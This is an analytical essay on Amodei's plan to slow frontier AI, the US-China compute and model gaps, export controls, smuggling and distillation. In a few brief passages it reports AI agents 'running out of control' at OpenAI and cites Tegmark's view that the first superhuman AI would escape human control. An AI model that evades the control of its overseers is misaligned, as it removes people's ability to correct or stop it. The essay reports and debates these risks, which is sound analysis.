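Amodei believes that the first country whose AI can improve itself may gain a lead that nobody can close. He now asks democracies to approach that point very slowly, if at all. They would be holding back from a step that could make their lead permanent, which is safe only as long as China can't take it either. His plan therefore depends more on export controls, and is more fragile, because the controls would have to work for as long as the slowdown lasted, even though smuggling and distillation already weaken them.

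### A race that nobody wins

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that the entente mistakes a suicide race, which everyone loses as soon as anyone reaches the finish line, for an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks developers are much closer to building AI that outperforms humans at everything than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country built it first would lose control of it. He wants the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and to concentrate on AI tools that people can control.

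The buffer addresses this only if a year or two of work would be enough to solve the control problem. Amodei says in Part 2 that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that authoritarian states would carry on regardless.

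Tegmark argues that evidence strong enough to make Anthropic stop might also convince Beijing, since the Communist Party has as much to lose as anyone from AI that nobody controls. Amodei accepted much of this in 2025. He told Schneider that really compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change how the United States and China behaved, and that people who wanted a pause should make finding it their "number one task". Without such evidence, he thought treaties might make things 10% safer, which was still worth having. The Hugging Face attack changed his mind about slowing down, but he still supports export controls in case it does not change China's position.

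### What counts as a lead

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots, or uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, energy, production lines and trained units, which a top benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard wants to know which advantage would let one side do something the other couldn't counter, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

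Amodei's best answer is that AI which can do most intellectual work would improve everything else on Bauschard's list, including drone design and production speed. This is plausible for design but less so for production, because mines and factories take years to build however good the planning is, and China already has more manufacturing capacity than the United States. China could therefore stay ahead in drones even if the United States had a modest lead in models. The answer is much stronger for a lead that has begun to compound through recursive self-improvement, but Amodei now wants democracies to avoid pursuing that kind of lead.

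Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey governments when he discusses China, while fearing in other discussions that it will escape control. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes from the September essay first says that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and only then considers what China could do if its AI stayed under control. The word "preventing" is the weak point in Amodei's passage, since in the same essay he describes agents running out of control at OpenAI and lesser incidents at his own company.

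Bauschard's most serious argument is that an American lead could provoke Beijing. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei himself worries that powerful AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and blinding its satellites. If it could, China has good reason to fear an American lead, especially because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller. Taiwan also makes most of the chips on which the American lead depends.

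Amodei could reply that a close race is dangerous too, and that China would feel the same pressure to act whenever it thought the United States was about to win. Pacing might relieve some of that pressure by delaying the decisive moment. But Beijing would have to believe that the Americans were going slowly, and it would need some way to check.

Other critics worry that slowing down will let China win. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd, Elliot Leavy (2026) sided with Donald Trump's instinct that the race must be won. Amodei's limit on the slowdown is meant to prevent China from winning, because democracies would stop slowing before China caught up. Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation will also have less to copy if American progress slows, which supports his case.

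But the limit depends on an accurate estimate of the lead. If China has trained a model in secret, as Amodei warned in July that it might, the United States can't judge its lead from the models that Chinese companies publish. Counting China's chips would give a rough upper bound on what the country could have trained, but smuggled chips and rented foreign datacenters make the count less reliable.

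### Restricting a rival and asking for its help

Chinese officials treated the September essay mainly as a demand for more controls. In it, Amodei repeated his demands on chips, chipmaking equipment and smuggling, and also asked Washington to act against remote access to foreign datacenters. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", which equated a chief executive's blog post with government policy. Researchers gathered by Global Times argued that he wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

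Some people who build Chinese models share the distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the day after the essay appeared. Liu expected AI to take over his speciality within a year or so. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei had used nearly the same reasoning in January to explain why one company could not stop. Liu added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

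Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, agrees with Amodei about chips but criticizes his manner, writing in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "an aggressively adversarial framing" was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Amodei would lose nothing by softening his language, but the main problem would remain, which is what the United States is offering. China would have to agree to slow down while it was behind and short of chips, and so accept its disadvantage for as long as the agreement lasted. The obvious concession would be to sell China more chips, but Amodei rules that out by insisting on keeping the controls.

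The Cold War suggests that countries can restrict trade with a rival and still cooperate with it, within limits. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. They kept those restrictions when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, and when the two agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons in 1963, and it accepted limits on its missiles only after it had roughly caught up. By analogy, China might agree to exchange warnings while it is behind in AI, but refuse to limit its development until it has caught up. Amodei wants an agreement that limits development, along with a policy that keeps China from catching up.

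A slowdown would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which satellites could count. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this and concludes that the race can't slow down. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide such checks in democracies, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting foreign evaluators into its laboratories, or Washington letting in Chinese ones.

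The two governments' agreement so far is much closer to the hotline of 1963. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September, eleven days after the commerce ministry's remarks about hegemony, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. Amodei welcomed the new incident channel in a footnote to Part 2.

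In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also wanted the two countries to compare their standards for testing large models, according to a Chinese-language report by the broadcaster Phoenix (2026). Neither government has promised to slow AI development, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

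China agreed to the hotline while it still could not legally buy the best American chips, which is evidence against the claim that export controls make all cooperation impossible. But the United States was licensing sales of the H200 at the time, and the rule on remote access and the bills in Congress came closer to taking effect only afterwards. Beijing has shown that it will talk under partial controls, but it has not yet had to decide whether to keep talking under the near-total ban that Amodei wants.

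## What measurements of the US–China gap show

Amodei's case rests partly on how short of compute China is and how far its models trail American ones, both of which outsiders can roughly check. China has far fewer AI chips than the US, but its models are surprisingly close behind. Amodei's plan to use a lead to work on safety depends on the gap between the models.

### Chips

The most direct evidence comes from satellite photographs of a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI datacenters in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identified and measured the cooling units on each building. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power they can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for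 AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running. From Huawei's sales figures, Epoch inferred that these held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Epoch then converted these into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would have the same peak speed. Horinger came to about 81,000, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. The estimate indicates how large a model Huawei could train in one place, but it is a poor guide to China's total capacity because the country has other sites. Epoch thinks two of them probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

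Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. The analysis forecasts that Huawei will produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It calculates each company's total by multiplying the number of chips the company expects to make by the performance of each chip. Epoch's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also puts Huawei's 2026 output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

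Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11%. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that China is years behind in making chips. It also weakens Jensen Huang's warning that the controls hand Huawei a protected market, because Huawei can't make enough chips to fill it.

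But Chinese companies also use American chips, so Huawei's output understates how much compute they have. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that the United States has six or seven times as much compute as is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The writer Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Such totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses H100-equivalents, but warns that peak speed alone does not determine how useful a chip is, and that Washington can't know how China uses compute without requiring sellers to identify their customers.

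Chinese labs are also using domestic chips for more of their AI work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Serving a finished model is easier than training one because the work splits into separate requests, while a training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are only beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Even if Huawei's chips only served models, they would help Chinese labs keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training.

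### Models

The best-known recent estimate of the model gap is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before the calculation on 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the estimate depends partly on when someone makes it.

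The measured gap also depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on a different scale, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). In May, Epoch AI used its own index and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to Amodei's military argument than general ability does. Epoch AI put the lag there at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

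Public tests probably overstate the ability of Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also considers closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

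All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. American labs may have privately matched Kimi's score well before Fable 5.1 came out, and Anthropic has now paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Such a pause would shrink the measured gap without bringing China any closer to American labs' internal models. Chinese companies also hold models back, and Anthropic thinks they are increasingly keeping their best ones proprietary. Wang estimates a gap of six to nine months for the leading labs as a whole. DeepSeek researchers, who have good reason to want an accurate answer, privately put the gap at three to six months in October, according to reporting by The Information cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

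### Why a large chip gap leaves a small model gap

Part of the puzzle disappears when both gaps are in the same units. By the estimate Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations, effective compute at the frontier grows about fortyfold a year. Suppose the leader and the follower both grow at that rate, and the follower has *k* times less. The follower then reaches any given level later by

lag in months = 12 × log *k* ÷ log 40.

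A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about six months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth would be only ten and a half months behind. The calculation is crude, since countries use much of their compute to serve customers, and Amodei's growth rate was a rough figure from March 2025. But it shows that a big disadvantage in chips can mean a short delay when the frontier is moving this fast.

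Huawei produces a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, yet China has a seventh as much as America, and its lag on public tests is sometimes closer to three months than six. Anthropic attributes both the extra compute and the short lag to Chinese labs evading the export controls. It says they get more compute by smuggling chips in and renting others abroad, and get more ability from the compute they have by distilling American models.

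Evidence of smuggling is strong, but the total isn't known precisely. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nanos and colleagues looked for wider smuggling in customs data. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this mismatch has legal explanations, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers reach, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos's firm estimates that at least about $11 billion of smuggling is visible in public statistics this year. Its larger estimate,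 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips, is harder for outsiders to check, and the firm sells its more detailed data to subscribers.

Renting compute abroad was legal until this autumn, and it may have mattered more. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian article based on South China Morning Post reporting, says Chinese firms are renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad this year, roughly twelve times Horinger's compute. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute this way, and Parekh relays the claim that this compute played a vital role in training Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the model's success had led a US agency to start mapping the practice.

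The effect of distillation is harder to measure. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts that harvest its models' answers, but the number of accounts does not show how much a Chinese model gained from them. The best available figure again comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who guessed that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. That would mean distillation saves Chinese labs three to six months.

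The rival explanation is that Chinese engineers have learned to get more from less compute, so controls matter less than Amodei thinks. Hugging Face describes increasingly compute-efficient open models, and Lambert is surprised that the closed models' margin did not grow in line with their advantage in compute. Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies compute but can't replace it. A lab discovers better methods by running experiments, which need chips, and an American lab can use the same methods on a much larger cluster.

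Anthropic is right that efficiency does not remove the need for chips, and the risks Chinese companies have taken to get Nvidia's suggest that they agree. But a lab that relies on smuggled chips and distillation still needs good engineering to train a competitive model. Access to chips can't be the only thing that determines which labs keep up. Amazon has unrestricted access to American chips, yet by Raschka's calculation its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi.

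### What the controls have achieved

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what Chinese labs would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. Smaller budgets would have limited them anyway. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing might also have rationed imports to protect Huawei, as it did with the H200, in which case some of the chip shortage would exist even without American controls.

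Because chips reached China despite the controls, a small gap could mean either that denying chips does little or that the United States never really denied them. The trend over time doesn't show which is true. AISI found the cyber gap narrowing between 2025 and 2026, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that the overall gap was smallest around January 2025.

Models of future supply can isolate the effect on compute, if not on ability. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group modelled two policies:

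- If the United States enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and ended H200 licences, the American advantage in compute would double from six to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17 times if China's chipmakers struggled, or fall to five times if they did well.
- If it sold China access through American cloud companies instead, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030.

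Controls can probably make a large difference to China's compute for a few years. After that, their effect depends mostly on how well China's own chip factories do. Rhodium's ratios depend on assumptions about Chinese chipmaking, for which the optimistic and pessimistic cases differ more than threefold.

A better test is under way, because American labs began policing distillation much more aggressively in September and the remote-access rule gives existing datacenters until about mid-February to obtain licences. Anthropic's explanation will look much stronger if the best Chinese models of late 2027 trail American ones by nine months, while efficient engineering will look like a much stronger explanation if the gap is still three months. It will be hard to say how much of any change came from chips, because the two restrictions arrived together.

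### The buffer in numbers

The simplest version of Amodei's plan is a subtraction:

remaining lead = current lead − time spent on caution.

Time spent on caution here means the delay it causes, so a year at half speed counts as six months. The formula assumes that the leader loses exactly that much progress and that China keeps its present pace.

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. In November he announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The table shows how many months of each lead above would remain after each of these delays. A negative number means China would be ahead.

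| Current lead | After six weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Raschka) | 1.5 | −9 | −21 |
| 9 (DeepSeek researchers, if distillation ended) | 7.5 | −3 | −15 |
| 12 (Anthropic's scenario, low end) | 10.5 | 0 | −12 |
| 24 (Anthropic's scenario, high end) | 22.5 | 12 | 0 |

A three-month lead is shorter than even one of the years of caution Amodei wants. A six-week delay would use up about half of it, but only if every American lab waited. OpenAI and Google did not promise to wait, so Anthropic's delay reduces the US lead by less than the table suggests, and it also adds less safety. A year of caution would use up a twelve-month lead. Only a lead at the top of Anthropic's range would allow a year of extra work and still leave the United States clearly ahead.

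Chip controls alone probably could not produce such a lead. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At Amodei's figure of fortyfold annual growth, that amounts to a lead of about eight months. A 12-month lead would require 40 times China's compute, and a 24-month lead would require 1,600 times. Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, and it expects the advantage to compound as AI does more of the research. It may be right about the compounding, but much of the lead would then come from the rapid self-improvement that Amodei now wants to limit by law.

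China might slow down during an American pause, however, because its labs can copy only what American labs have already built. If the United States paused for a year with a three-month lead, Chinese labs could keep distilling existing models until they caught up, but would then have to advance on their own. If copying accounts for half their speed, they would finish the year about four and a half months ahead, instead of the nine in the table. If American labs had already stopped the copying and built a nine-month lead before the pause, China would move at half speed all year and still finish three months behind.

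That outcome would suit Amodei, but the half-speed assumption is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true share. China's pace could rise, because its labs, like American ones, use AI to speed up their research.
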